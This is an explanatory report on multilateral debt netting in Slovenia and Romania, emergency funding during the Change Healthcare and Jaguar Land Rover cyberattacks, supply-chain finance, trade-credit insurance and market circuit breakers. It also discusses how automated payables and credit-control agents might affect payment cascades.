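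## Can cancelling debts against each other shrink a cascade?

Suppose A owes B 100, B owes C 90 and C owes A 80. If all three agree to take 80 off each debt, A owes B 20, B owes C 10 and C owes nothing. This is called netting, and here it cuts total debt from 270 to 30 without anyone making a payment. It doesn't make anyone richer. A still owes 20 more than it is due to receive, and B and C are each still due to receive 10 more than they owe.

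Netting helps most when firms are waiting for one another. Suppose all three accounts are empty and each firm will pay only after its own customer has paid. A waits for C, C waits for B, and B waits for A, so nobody pays. After netting, A needs 20 in cash instead of 100. In principle, 20 in cash going round the loop repeatedly could also clear the debts, but only if no firm kept it.

Netting can't reduce the debts in a chain without a loop. If A owes B 100, B owes C 90 and C owes D 80, but D owes the others nothing, there are no debts to cancel against each other. Someone outside the chain has to add money, for example by lending A 80, which then passes through B and C to D. The debts between the firms fall by 240, but A now owes the lender 80.

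### Finding loops among thousands of firms

Netting software treats each firm as a point and each debt as an arrow from debtor to creditor. It first finds groups of firms in which you can follow the arrows from any member to any other. Every loop lies inside such a group, so the software can ignore debts outside these groups. It then picks a loop, subtracts the smallest debt in the loop from every debt in it, and repeats until no loops are left.

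*Multilateral Clearing on Invoice Graphs* (De la Rosa Esteva and Madugula, 2026) describes this method, which Romania's state netting service uses. In the paper's 2021 data, only 23% of 11,725 Romanian firms belonged to any such group, so the other 77% could not take part in a loop.

Listing the loops is quick. A later paper, *Atomic Common-Day Invoice Clearing under Causal Daily Scheduling* (Esteva de la Rosa and Madugula, 2026), reports a search that took under 16 seconds to find 899,363 loops of up to eight firms among the Romanian invoices issued in 2020.

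Choosing between loops is harder, because the same debt can belong to many of them. Suppose X and Y owe each other 100. Y also owes Z 100, Z owes W 100, and W owes X 100. Cancelling the debts between X and Y clears 200 but uses up X's debt to Y, which is also part of the four-firm loop. Cancelling that loop instead clears 400. Fleischman, Dini and Littera (2020), in *Liquidity-Saving through Obligation-Clearing and Mutual Credit*, explain that Slovenia's software avoids this problem by finding the largest combination of overlapping loops and cancelling it all at once.

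### Slovenia and Romania

Slovenia began netting company debts in 1991, when it became independent and lost much of its Yugoslav market. In Romania, firms have to report overdue invoices, and the Ministry of Economy runs the netting service.

| Country and year | Debt cleared | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia, 1992 | | 7.6% |
| Slovenia, 2012 | €683 million | 1.9% |
| Slovenia, 2019 | €209 million | 0.5% |
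| Romania, 2002 | €6.4 billion | 13.1% |
| Romania, 2009 | €3.7 billion | 3.2% |
| Romania, 2017 | €1.3 billion | 0.7% |

From 2000 to 2017, the Romanian service cleared €64.6 billion through 391,468 loops. Its best year was 2002.

Fleischman and colleagues argue that firms turn to netting when cash is scarce. About 14,000 Slovenian companies took part in 2012, after the financial crisis, but only 2,700 did in 2019. The Romanian figures support this less clearly. The amount cleared fell from €3.8 billion in 2008 to €3.6 billion in 2010, although the number of loops rose by 30%.

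Netting in Slovenia has since become very small. AJPES, the public agency that runs the service, cancelled about €58 million of debt in 2025, according to the monthly reports in its *Poročilo o večstranskem pobotu* (2025). In an average month, about 1,000 debtors reported €201 million of debts, of which AJPES took €34 million into account and cancelled €4.8 million, or 2.4% of the reported total. About two-thirds of the reported debt fell under the compulsory part of the scheme. Even with compulsory reporting, little debt is cancelled when few firms are in the system, because a debt can be part of a loop only if its creditor has also reported debts.

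### Adding credit to the loops

Fleischman and colleagues tested how much more debt a netting system could clear if it included a source of credit. They used 138,378 transactions from 2019 between 3,199 members of Sardex, an Italian network whose members pay one another in credits instead of euros. They treated the credits as ordinary euro debts and assumed every payment waited until the end of the month.

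Netting alone cleared about a quarter of the debt. Credit lines averaging 2% of a firm's annual sales, or about a week of sales, did about as well on their own, and the two together cleared about half. Credit lets netting work on chains. The first firm in the chain borrows from the network, the last ends up with a credit balance, and the debts in between disappear.

These estimates are probably high for an ordinary economy. Sardex members join to trade with one another, so their debts form loops unusually easily. The last firm in a chain also has to accept a credit balance that it can spend only within the network. The paper lists Sardex and the company that makes Slovenia's netting software among its authors' employers, and both companies have an interest in the result.

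Fleischman and colleagues also suggest including the tax authority. Nearly every firm owes tax, and governments buy from many firms, so this could turn many chains into loops.

### What 750,000 Romanian invoices show

The largest test of netting uses 749,952 Romanian invoices issued between 2012 and 2023, with a total face value of €99.7 billion. *Beyond Invoice Volumes* finds that the largest 1% of these invoices hold 81% of the value. The median invoice is €1,272 and the largest is €1.9 billion. A netting system could therefore clear most of the money by handling about 7,500 invoices, and most small firms would notice no difference, so the total cleared is a poor measure of how many firms netting protects.

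Esteva de la Rosa and Madugula simulated daily netting of all these invoices. Each day, the software could use only invoices already issued and not yet past their due dates. Loops of up to eight firms cleared 43% of the total value. The share varied enormously from year to year:

| Year of invoices | Firms in the data | Share cleared by loops |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 184 | 0.04% |
| 2018 | 1,160 | 3.5% |
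| 2019 | 25,383 | 14% |
| 2020 | 63,371 | 43% |
| 2022 | 3,743 | 53% |

Larger groups of firms usually had more loops of debt, but in 2022 a small group did best because 69% of the links between its firms ran in both directions.

These percentages probably overstate what netting could do. The data include each invoice's face value but not how much of it was still unpaid, so the simulation may cancel invoices that buyers had already paid. The invoices are also not a random sample of Romanian trade, because reporting changed sharply over the years.

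*Beyond Invoice Volumes* also warns against treating these debts as a measure of danger. The data leave out defaults, payment dates and disputes. The paper scores each firm by the debts around it in the network, and one firm with only €160,000 of invoices scores €62 million because it trades with a very large partner, though it could not lose nearly that much on its invoices. The score also did not improve on a firm's own due dates for forecasting how much debt would soon fall due.

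### Redirecting payments along a chain

The two clearing papers also test a way to reduce debts in a chain without needing a loop or a loan. If A owes B 100 and B owes C 90, A can pay 90 straight to C. B's debt to C disappears, and A owes B only 10. The total paid to settle both debts falls from 190 to 100.

On the 2021 invoices, de la Rosa Esteva and Madugula found that loops alone cleared 21% of the value, while redirected payments cleared 54%. In the later paper, the figures for the same year are 37% and 43%. That analysis dropped some invoices, carried leftover ones from month to month and used the loops that cleared the most instead of the shortest ones. Redirecting's large advantage in the first paper therefore came partly from a weak version of netting. Over all twelve years, redirecting cleared 48%, five percentage points more than loops.

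Pairs of firms that owed each other money accounted for between 67% and 81% of the amount cleared in the four years that the later paper covered. Two firms can cancel such debts without a network.

Redirecting debts can also remove the buffers that stop a cascade. In the first section's chain, A could pay only 40, but D still got its 80 because B and C each added 20 of their own cash. Suppose A's debts had first been redirected so that A owed C 90 and B 10. A would pay C 36 and B 4. With its own 20, C could pay D only 56, so D would lose 24. B would keep its 20 because it no longer stood between A and C.

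This happens only if the redirection ends B's debt to C immediately. If that debt lasts until A has paid, C can still collect 24 from B, and D gets its 80. De la Rosa Esteva and Madugula favour this arrangement and suggest that firms set limits on whose debts they will accept.

### Fewer defaults, but different losers

Cancelling a loop of debts looks safer because it does not move claims to new debtors, and it shrinks each firm's claim on a failing customer. But the firm that fails usually owes money outside the loop too, and those creditors can lose out.

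In the earlier loop, A owes B 100, B owes C 90 and C owes A 80. Suppose A also has an unsecured bank debt of 100, and A's only asset is the 80 that C owes it. B and C each have 20 in cash. A then goes bankrupt, and its money is shared out under the clearing rule.

| | No netting | Netting before A fails |
|---|---|---|
| B recovers from A | 40 of 100 | 0 of 20 |
| The bank recovers from A | 40 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
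| B pays C | 60 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| Firms that can't pay in full | A and B | A |

Netting saves B, and C gets all its money, but the bank loses 100 instead of 60. A's creditors lose 120 in total either way. *Beyond Invoice Volumes* reports the same pattern from a study by Gaffeo and colleagues (2018), which found that netting among many parties can reduce the number of defaults while shifting the remaining losses between creditors. The shift probably makes a cascade smaller if the creditor outside the loop is a large bank, but if it is a small supplier, the cascade may only start somewhere else.

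Netting can also hurt a firm that is merely short of cash. If C paid A 80 in cash, A could pay Friday's wages first and ask B to wait. Netting instead puts the whole 80 toward A's debt to B, leaving nothing for wages. A loses the option of paying late, which the French and Swedish evidence suggests is an important buffer.

### When a court can undo it

The bank in the example has a reason to object, and insolvency law often supports its objection. In most countries, a central principle is that creditors of the same rank share a bankrupt firm's assets equally, and netting lets B take more than its share.

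The airlines in *British Eagle v Air France* (1975) settled what they owed one another every month through a clearing house. After British Eagle went into liquidation, its liquidator demanded that Air France pay its debt directly. Britain's House of Lords agreed by three votes to two, because the airlines' agreement could not take an asset away from British Eagle's other creditors. Later laws protect netting in many payment systems and financial markets, but a private scheme for ordinary invoices may not have the same protection.

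That case was about debts the clearing house had not yet settled. Netting completed before the bankruptcy is safer, but it can still be challenged in some countries. In the United States, a bankruptcy trustee can often recover what a creditor received in the 90 days before the bankruptcy if receiving it left the creditor better off than a liquidation would have. If a court reversed the netting in the example, C would owe A's estate 80 again, and B would owe C 90 again. The cascade that netting had prevented could then happen months later, after B had spent its cash.

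### What agents could add

Agents could look for loops continuously. Half the Romanian invoices were due within 10 days of issue, so a system that ran once a month would miss many of them until they were overdue. Credit-control agents may stop deliveries soon after a due date. If netting ran first, agents in the three-firm loop would see 30 of overdue debt instead of 270 and have less reason to act. In a chain without a loop, netting would not reduce the overdue debt.

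Agents would also make it easy to include small invoices. These add little to the total value, but cancelling a €1,000 bill may matter more to a small supplier than any cancellation among the largest 1% of invoices.

No firm can see a whole loop from its own books, however. A knows that it owes B and that C owes it, but not that B owes C. So the agents need a shared record of debts, but firms may be reluctant to contribute to one because it would reveal their customers and suppliers. *Balancing the Payment System* (2020) points to electronic invoicing and tax reporting as new sources of such data. Tax authorities in many countries already receive invoices electronically, so a state system might require less new disclosure than a private one.

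Esteva de la Rosa and Madugula instead propose that each firm's agent look only at its own customers and suppliers. B's agent can see that A owes B and B owes C, and can suggest that A pay C directly. This needs the consent of at most three firms, whereas a loop can need eight. If each firm agrees 90% of the time, three firms all agree 73% of the time and eight firms only 43%. The language models would find partners and negotiate terms, such as compensation for A if it has to pay sooner. A fixed program would calculate the amounts and change either all the debts in the deal or none. Nobody has tested this design, and it would still need rules for when the old debts end.

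Agents would need much cleaner data to cancel debts against each other. In the Romanian records, 58,239 invoices match at least one other in everything except the invoice number, and one invoice is due in the year 5656. If two matching records are the same invoice, an agent could cancel the debt twice. Disputes, the main cause of unpaid bills in the French register, are an even bigger problem, because a buyer whose agent cancels a disputed invoice against another debt has in effect paid it.

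Agents would also need clear authority to cancel debts. Permission to pay an invoice does not automatically include permission to give up a claim on a customer, and the checks that payment systems make on a transfer don't apply when no money moves. Each firm would have to state in advance which debts its agent may cancel, up to what amount and with whom. Slovenia and Romania each have a public body that runs netting under rules firms already know. A private network of agents would have to set up a similar body and rules by contract, which would not bind creditors who hadn't signed it.

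## Which emergency funding holds up when payments stop?

Netting can't help a chain in which the debts form no loop, so somebody has to put money into it, whether the firm itself, its bank, an insurer, a large customer or the state. Two recent stoppages of shared automated systems tested most of these sources. In 2024 a cyberattack on Change Healthcare cut off much of US medical billing, and in 2025 another halted production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). Big companies and the US government supplied billions, but the money often arrived later than the weakest firms needed it. Supply-chain finance and trade-credit insurance look less dependable, because financiers and insurers can pull out within days.

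### Cash and credit lines

A firm can use its own cash immediately and nobody else can withdraw it, but many firms hold little, as the French data showed. A British parliamentary committee noted that some small JLR suppliers might run out of funds in as little as a week, according to S&P Global's *UK government mulls financial aid for Jaguar Land Rover suppliers*.

Suppose a parts maker spends £6,000 a day on wages, rent and other bills that continue while its plant is idle. JLR announced the attack on 2 September 2025 and began restarting production on 8 October, 36 days later. If the parts maker's plant is idle for that long, its bills come to £216,000. A week's cash covers £42,000, so it has to find the other £174,000 elsewhere.

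A credit line is a bank's promise to lend up to a limit whenever the firm asks, usually for a small fee on the unused part. Drawing on it takes about a day. The Swedish bank customers described earlier had used less than half of their lines. But a bank can typically refuse to lend to a large company that has broken a term of the loan, such as a minimum level of profit, and it can cancel many small firms' overdrafts at any time. Some limits also fall with the value of the collateral, as Saks's did when its inventory ran low. Similarly, a firm that borrows against its invoices gets no new collateral while its billing system is down.

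The loan a company can get after a shock depends heavily on which company is borrowing. JLR already had an unused £1.7 billion credit line, and JLR (2025) reports that it signed a further £2 billion short-term loan on 22 September, 20 days after announcing the attack. Treasury Today reports much worse terms for one small supplier, whose owner said a lender wanted a personal guarantee and 16% interest.

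### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare is a clearinghouse that passes bills from hospitals, doctors and pharmacies to insurers. It belongs to UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. In a letter to the company, US senators Wyden and Warren (2025) put its share at roughly 45% of the country's health care transactions. Hackers attacked it on 21 February 2024, and the company took services offline. Hospitals went on treating patients and paying staff but could not send many of their bills. This was close to a pure case of illiquidity, because the insurers still had the money and the health care providers were solvent.

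The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals' Finances* (2024) reports a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals from 9 to 12 March, about two and a half weeks after the attack. Of these hospitals, 94% reported some financial harm and 82% reported an effect on cash flow. Nearly 60% of those with a cash-flow problem put the effect at $1 million a day or more. Hospitals in trouble were probably more likely to answer, and the association was campaigning for federal help at the time.

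Billing data give a more cautious estimate. HFMA's *Hospital payments have been substantially affected by the Change Healthcare cyberattack* (2024) reports an analysis by the analytics company Strata, which compared the revenue of more than 1,600 hospitals with what they should have received. Strata found that the hospitals were 16.5% to 17.9% short for the first quarter, and that the smallest were 20.4% short in March. The attack came more than halfway through the quarter, so a quarterly shortfall this large probably means that many bills for care in January and early February were still unpaid when the system went down.

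UnitedHealth's own bank, Optum Financial, was one of two lenders that stepped in, and it began offering interest-free loans nine days after the attack. According to Wyden and Warren, it first offered them only to a limited number of providers and on onerous conditions, then widened the programme under pressure. By 27 March it had advanced more than $3.3 billion, over 40% of it to hospitals and clinics that serve high-risk patients (Carrier Management, 2024).

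Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, announced its own advances on 9 March, 17 days after the attack, according to the physical therapists' association APTA (2024). A provider could get up to 30 days of its usual Medicare payments, and Medicare would recover the money from later claims. Its contractors aimed to answer most requests within five business days, according to ASHE's *CMS clarifies relief for providers impacted by Change Healthcare cyberattack*, so a hospital that applied on the first working day could expect an answer almost four weeks after the attack. Some hospitals had taken out private loans to keep operating, according to the American Hospital Association's *Congress Urged to Help Hospitals Impacted by Change Healthcare Cyberattack*.

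| | UnitedHealth's loans | Medicare's advances |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | 9 days after the attack | 17 days after the attack |
| Total | $9.0 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Method of repayment | Providers repay on request, or UnitedHealth withholds later claims payments | Medicare deducts it from later claims |
| Repaid | 50% by the end of 2024, 69% by the end of 2025 | Over 96% by mid-June 2024 |

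The UnitedHealth figures come from its cash-flow statements, collected in edgar.tools' *UNITEDHEALTH GROUP INC*. In those statements, about $2.8 billion had no recorded repayment at the end of 2025. The Medicare figures come from the agency that runs the programme (CMS, 2024).

### Who got the advances

Only 11% of nearly 4,400 hospitals applied for and received Medicare's advances. Those hospitals' Medicare revenue fell by an average of 66% in the first six weeks, compared with the same weeks a year earlier. *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* (McDill, 2025) describes the research, in which Hannah Neprash and colleagues at the University of Minnesota compared the advances with hospitals' actual Medicare revenue.

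Losing 66% of revenue for 42 days means losing about 28 days' worth, so an advance of 30 days' revenue was about right on average. But the advance did not vary with how much each hospital lost. A hospital that lost 30% of its Medicare revenue was short by 13 days' worth, and one that lost all of it was short by 42. *CMS Overpaid Many Hospitals After Change Healthcare Cyberattack, While Hundreds Missed Out* (Asser, 2025) reports that the median recipient got $314,302 more than it had lost. About a third of recipients got at least $1 million too much, and another third got too little.

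Another 312 hospitals with similar or worse losses got nothing from Medicare. They were more likely to be rural and outside large hospital groups. Hospitals had to apply and declare that the attack had disrupted their claims, which Asser suggests put small hospitals with few administrators at a disadvantage. Some of the 312 may have received money from UnitedHealth instead. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS' Change Healthcare hack relief funds overpaid most receiving hospitals* says the same may be true of recipients that got too little.

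### Getting the money back

Medicare recovered its advances quickly because hospitals were billing it again and it could deduct the advances from their payments. These deductions are harmless if the backlog of old bills also gets paid. Suppose a clinic normally receives $100,000 a month, misses a month and borrows $100,000. When billing resumes, it receives $200,000, repays the loan and has its usual $100,000 left. If insurers reject a fifth of the backlog, it receives $180,000 and has only $80,000 left after the deduction. The clinic is then short of cash again, and late payments won't cover this second shortfall.

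Some practices were in this position, with delayed payments turning into permanent losses. The American Medical Association reported, in a letter that Wyden and Warren quote, that insurers kept rejecting claims from the outage because the practices had missed filing deadlines while the system was down.

The same letter reported that Optum unexpectedly demanded immediate repayment of loans, sometimes of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and threatened to withhold current claims payments from practices that did not pay within five business days. UnitedHealth told Senate staff that it asks for repayment within 45 days, contacts the borrower repeatedly, and sends the five-day notice only if it gets no answer. Either way, the lender's sister company was one of the borrower's main customers, which made the loans easy to collect and left the borrower in a weak position to negotiate.

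UnitedHealth could lend $9 billion because it had about $25 billion in cash when the year began. A software company that runs payables agents for thousands of small firms could cause a similar stoppage and have far too little cash to cover it. Nobody has seen this happen, but it seems obviously worth checking how much cash the vendor has before so many firms depend on one platform.

### Jaguar Land Rover

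The attack on JLR harmed suppliers in two ways, at different times. JLR's payment systems went down, so suppliers could not rely on getting paid for parts they had already delivered. JLR also stopped ordering. It usually pays 60 days after the invoice, so parts from July and August fell due in September and October, while the money for parts that it never ordered in September would have arrived in November. (This timing is an inference from the payment terms, and firms further down the chain have terms of their own.)

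The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that rates cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers whose orders were cancelled or delayed. The modelled range was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and most of the cost was lost output. The estimate doesn't show how many suppliers ran out of cash.

The government responded by guaranteeing a £1.5 billion loan. Under such a guarantee, a commercial bank lends to the carmaker, and UK Export Finance, a government agency, promises to cover much of the bank's loss if the carmaker can't repay. Suppliers benefit only if the carmaker borrows the money and uses it to pay them sooner or order more. Ministers announced the guarantee at the end of September, and JLR secured the loan in October.

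No money from the £1.5bn state-backed loan had reached suppliers by the middle of 2026, because JLR had not borrowed any. The loan was undrawn on 31 December 2025 (JLR, 2026) and still undrawn on 30 June 2026 (JLR, 2026). When it first emerged that JLR had not used the loan, suppliers accused ministers of misleading the public about the scale of their help, according to *Government under fire as Jaguar Land Rover leaves £1.5bn state-backed loan untouched*.

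The heads of three West Midlands chambers of commerce had already written to the industry minister that many firms were running out of cash, and asked for further measures if the guarantee did not "flow to suppliers" (City AM's *Jaguar Land Rover to bailout suppliers after state ‘rescue’ stalls*). The economist David Bailey told Treasury Today that a loan that steadies JLR or its direct suppliers doesn't necessarily prevent insolvencies further down the chain. JLR also had no complete map of its supply chain, Automotive Logistics reports, so even a willing government would have struggled to send money to the right small firms.

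The guarantee may still have helped suppliers without being used, because a finance director who knows that £1.5 billion is available can spend the company's own cash on them more freely. But JLR ended September with £3.0 billion in cash, plus the £1.7 billion credit line and the £2 billion loan, so it could probably have afforded to help them anyway.

### Paying suppliers before they deliver

JLR's own money did reach some suppliers. During September it set up a help desk and paid outstanding invoices by hand, and in the week of 7 October it restored automatic payment. On that day, JLR (2025) also announced a scheme to pay suppliers early, later put at £500 million. It works as follows:

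1. JLR places an order with a qualifying supplier.
2. A bank working with JLR pays the supplier most of the price shortly afterwards.
3. The supplier makes and delivers the parts, sends its invoice and receives the rest.
4. JLR reimburses the supplier's financing costs while production restarts.

The supplier would normally have been paid 60 days after the invoice. The scheme paid up to 120 days earlier, which suggests that some orders come about two months before the invoice. Borrowing £100,000 for 120 days at 16% interest would cost a small supplier about £5,300, so the reimbursement was worth having.

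JLR started with the suppliers it needed most for the restart and said it would extend the scheme later, including to some firms that don't make parts. Customers seem to fund suppliers, and suppliers to tolerate late payment, because losing the other firm would cost more. A supplier that JLR could easily replace, or one that sold only to JLR's suppliers, was less likely to get help. The scheme came 35 days after JLR announced the attack, too late for any firm with a week's cash and no other help.

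The carmaker's own need for cash was greatest after the restart. It used up £791 million in the three months to September and £1.5 billion in the three months to December. US tariffs and a weak Chinese market caused some of this, but emergency funding that ends the day systems come back would probably still end too soon.

### Supply-chain finance

JLR's scheme resembles supply-chain finance, in which a bank or fund pays the supplier early, minus a small discount, and collects the full amount from the buyer on the due date. Ordinary supply-chain finance starts one step later than JLR's scheme, after the buyer has received the goods and approved the invoice. Because the funder is relying on a large buyer to pay, the discount can cost the supplier much less than taking out its own loan. On a £100,000 invoice paid 105 days early, an annual rate of 5% costs the supplier about £1,400, and a rate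 of 16% about £4,600.

The risk builds up because the buyer can use the arrangement to lengthen its payment terms. Suppose a buyer purchases £1,000 of parts a day from one supplier and moves its due date to 120 days, while a funder pays the supplier after 15. The funder is then owed £105,000. If the funder stops, the supplier either waits 120 days and has to find £105,000 elsewhere, or insists on payment after 15 days. If it insists, the buyer pays £1,000 a day for new parts and another £1,000 a day to the funder for old ones, for 105 days. Buyer and supplier lose the funding at the same time, probably when lenders already doubt the buyer.

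Carillion, a British construction and services company, had standard payment terms of 120 days and offered its suppliers earlier payment through its banks for a fee. It collapsed in January 2018 with about £29 million in cash and liabilities of nearly £7 billion. Suppliers that had already sold their invoices to a bank generally kept the money, while those still waiting for payment joined the other unsecured creditors. Credit rating agencies told the parliamentary inquiry into the collapse that Carillion's accounts had recorded as much as £498 million owed to banks as "other payables" instead of borrowing. An AI credit-control agent that read those accounts would have underestimated the risk, as people did.

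When Greensill Capital, a London supply-chain finance firm, failed in March 2021, its clients lost their funding whether or not they had missed a payment. Greensill paid suppliers and sold the resulting claims to investors, mainly through funds run by the bank Credit Suisse. Insurance against non-payment made these claims look safe. On 1 March, cover worth about $4.6 billion lapsed after the insurer declined to renew it. Credit Suisse froze $10 billion of the funds the same day, and Greensill filed for insolvency a week later. Greensill had also lent against sales that its clients only expected to make, so part of its "supply-chain finance" was ordinary risky lending.

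Before the American car-parts maker First Brands went bankrupt in September 2025, funders paid its suppliers early, and it raised cash by selling the invoices it had issued to customers. This financing came to roughly $3 billion, much of which lenders had not seen as debt. When First Brands tried to refinance its loans that summer, lenders asked for more information about the financing, and the company filed for bankruptcy within about two months. Its advisers then investigated whether it had sold some invoices more than once. An agent could check in seconds whether an invoice had already been sold, but only if every funder used a shared register.

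### Trade-credit insurance

Trade-credit insurance covers a supplier's losses when customers fail, up to a limit the insurer sets for each customer. The insurer typically pays about 90% of the loss. It may pay within weeks of a formal bankruptcy, but if the customer is only late, the supplier often has to wait about six months. The insurance is therefore better at preventing insolvency than at keeping a supplier from running out of cash. The supplier can get cash sooner if a bank is willing to lend against the insured invoices.

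Trade credit insurance also affects whether the supplier delivers at all. If a £10,000 order costs £9,000 to fill, a supplier with 90% cover gets its £9,000 back even if the customer never pays (ignoring the premium). Without cover, the order is worth filling only if the chance of default is below 10%. The insurer can usually cut the limit for new deliveries at short notice, though earlier ones stay covered. If it does, a customer that looks 15% likely to default loses its credit from every supplier that makes this calculation.

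Three insurers, now called Allianz Trade, Atradius and Coface, cover most of the world market for trade credit insurance. When one of them changes its opinion of a customer, the change can affect hundreds of that customer's suppliers on the same day, so many suppliers were relying on the same judgement long before AI agents. In 2008, insurers cut cover for firms that supplied the British retailer Woolworths. The suppliers asked for money sooner, which added to the strain on a company that was already failing, and it collapsed that November.

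Insurers reduced limits widely during that recession. In 2009 the British government offered up to £5 billion of extra cover to top up reduced limits, but suppliers used only a tiny fraction of it. The scheme came months after the cuts, each supplier had to buy the cover itself, and a supplier that had lost all its cover on a customer had nothing to top up.

In 2020, governments instead reinsured the insurers, agreeing to bear some of their losses. Germany promised in April to cover up to €30 billion, and the insurers handed over about two-thirds of their premiums and agreed to keep their limits broadly in place. Britain's scheme covered up to £10 billion, ran until June 2021 and was backdated to April 2020. Suppliers did not have to apply or even know about the reinsurance. Bankruptcies stayed unusually low because governments also supported firms and wages directly, so nobody knows how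 the reinsurance would have worked if losses had been heavy. But preventing insurers from withdrawing cover looks much easier than persuading thousands of small firms to replace it afterwards.

### Comparing the sources

| Source | When the money arrives | Who can get it | What takes it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own cash | At once | Firms that have saved it | Only spending it |
| Credit line | About a day | Mostly firms with good accounts or collateral | A broken loan condition, or shrinking collateral |
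| Trade-credit insurance | Weeks to six months | Suppliers with a policy | The insurer cuts cover on new deliveries |
| Supply-chain finance | Days after the buyer approves the invoice | Suppliers of large buyers that offer it | Doubts about the buyer, or about the funder |
| Advance from a large company | 9 days at UnitedHealth, 35 at JLR | Direct trading partners, often the most useful ones first | The large company's own trouble |
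| Public money | 17 days or more | Firms that apply, or the one firm with the guarantee | Rarely withdrawn in a crisis, but often late |

Insurance and supply-chain finance are cheap in good times because the insurer or funder can withdraw. Advances from large companies held up in 2024 and 2025 partly because UnitedHealth and JLR were rich enough to pay them. If the JLR attack had hit a carmaker as financially weak as Saks, its suppliers would have needed government support or their own savings.

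### Would agents use it up sooner?

No study has tested how agents behave when emergency credit is running short, so the following is inference. An agent that manages a firm's cash has a good reason to draw on a credit line early. Suppose the line is 10 and holding the unused cash costs a net 5% a year, or about 0.04 for a month. If losing access to the line at the wrong moment would cost the firm 5, drawing now is worthwhile when the chance of that exceeds about 0.8%. The model in the Bank for International Settlements' experiment acted on a risk of 0.5%, so a cautious agent could easily act on a risk of 0.8%.

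Suppose 100 firms have such lines with one bank, which can raise 300 at short notice. Twenty firms need the money. If only those 20 ask, the bank lends 200 and everybody gets paid. If agents at 60 firms react to the same bad news, they ask for 600, and the bank can meet only half. Unless the firms in real need happen to ask first, about ten of them get nothing.

The banking system as a whole is harder to exhaust. In March 2020, large US companies drew hundreds of billions of dollars from their credit lines within a few weeks. The banks could pay, partly because companies left much of the money on deposit and partly because the Federal Reserve lent freely. A specialist funder like Greensill doesn't hold its customers' deposits, so agents rushing to sell it invoices would probably drain it much sooner. Money a firm draws early becomes its own cash, the one source nobody can withdraw. If banks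 ration new loans after a rush, firms without credit lines are the most likely to suffer.

Insurance is more worrying. If an insurer covers 50 suppliers of one customer for £20,000 each, cutting those limits to zero removes cover from £1 million of credit. Today each supplier has to read the notice and decide what to do, which takes days or weeks. Credit-control agents that follow the insured limit would stop deliveries on credit above it the same afternoon. If the insurer's decision also came from an agent reacting to a rumour, no person would have checked whether the rumour was true. The customer's agent could send the insurer up-to-date accounts just as quickly, and the insurer could restore the limits within an hour. That would help a healthy firm hit by a false rumour, but not a firm whose accounts show it is short of cash.

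Agents should help most with money that firms have to apply for. Many of the 312 hospitals that Medicare missed probably had nobody free to understand the programme and fill in the forms, which an agent could have done on the first day. But an agent told to maximise cash would apply whether or not its firm needed the money. Even without agents, the median hospital that received an advance got more than it had lost. If a programme had a fixed budget, the money could run out before slower applicants arrived. Medicare knew each hospital's normal payments and could see them fall, so it could have sized the advances itself, as Neprash and colleagues recommend, and contacted the hospitals that had not applied.

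## Would pausing agents stop a cascade or spread it?

Pausing agents' payments would probably spread a cascade, while pausing their hostile reactions, such as halting deliveries, could stop one. Stock exchanges have long paused trading to calm markets, with mixed results. A halted share trade leaves nobody unpaid, because the buyer still has the money and the seller still has the shares, but a halted payment leaves the supplier unpaid on the due date.

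In the four-firm chain, suppose A has no trouble this time and pays B its 100. B now has 120 and owes C 90. Then B's software vendor finds a fault and switches off all its payables agents for a week. C receives nothing, pays D the 20 it has and leaves 60 unpaid. Every firm is solvent, and B has more than enough money, but the pause has made C default.

Two safeguards come up often in this debate. A circuit breaker automatically stops or slows an automated action at a set trigger, such as a 7% fall in share prices. A kill switch lets a person or another program shut an agent down immediately.

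### Halts in financial markets

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues recount in *The Flash Crash*, a mutual fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when others traded more. By 2:45 pm, waiting orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, during which traders could still place, change or cancel orders. Trading restarted with an auction, and by 3:08 the price was nearly back to where it had been.

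CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to bring back their buy orders. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing is consistent with its account. The pause did not stop the selling program, which ran until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

The pause covered only one market. Elsewhere, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier. The US market regulator responded with a halt that applies to all US exchanges at once. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the rule as a five-minute stop for a stock whose price swings 10% within five minutes. A platform that paused only its own credit-control agents would leave a similar gap, because suppliers using other software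 could still stop deliveries.

Kirilenko and colleagues also studied the 16 most active automated trading accounts, which handled about a third of the volume on the days before the crash. Their trading pattern didn't change as prices fell. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's sales, and they sold about 2,000 shortly before the pause. A safeguard designed to detect oddly behaving programs would probably have missed them. The exchange's safeguard instead checked whether waiting orders would move the price too far.

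Ten credit-control agents could each follow their usual rules and still, together, cut off a customer's credit. A useful trigger for pausing them would therefore measure how much credit the customer is losing, rather than whether any one agent is misbehaving.

China tried longer halts in January 2016. A 5% move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day, according to the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2016). The rule closed the market on its first day, 4 January. On 7 January, the index hit the 7% limit a minute after trading resumed after the 15-minute halt, DW reports, and the Shanghai exchange closed for the day at 9:58 am (HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016)). The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said the rule's negative effect had outweighed its positive one, according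 to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

Investors who expect a halt may sell early because they fear being unable to sell later. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model a market in which prices swing more and trading surges as the market nears the trigger, which makes a halt more likely. This is called the magnet effect, and their data support the model. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* also reports evidence of it in Chinese index futures.

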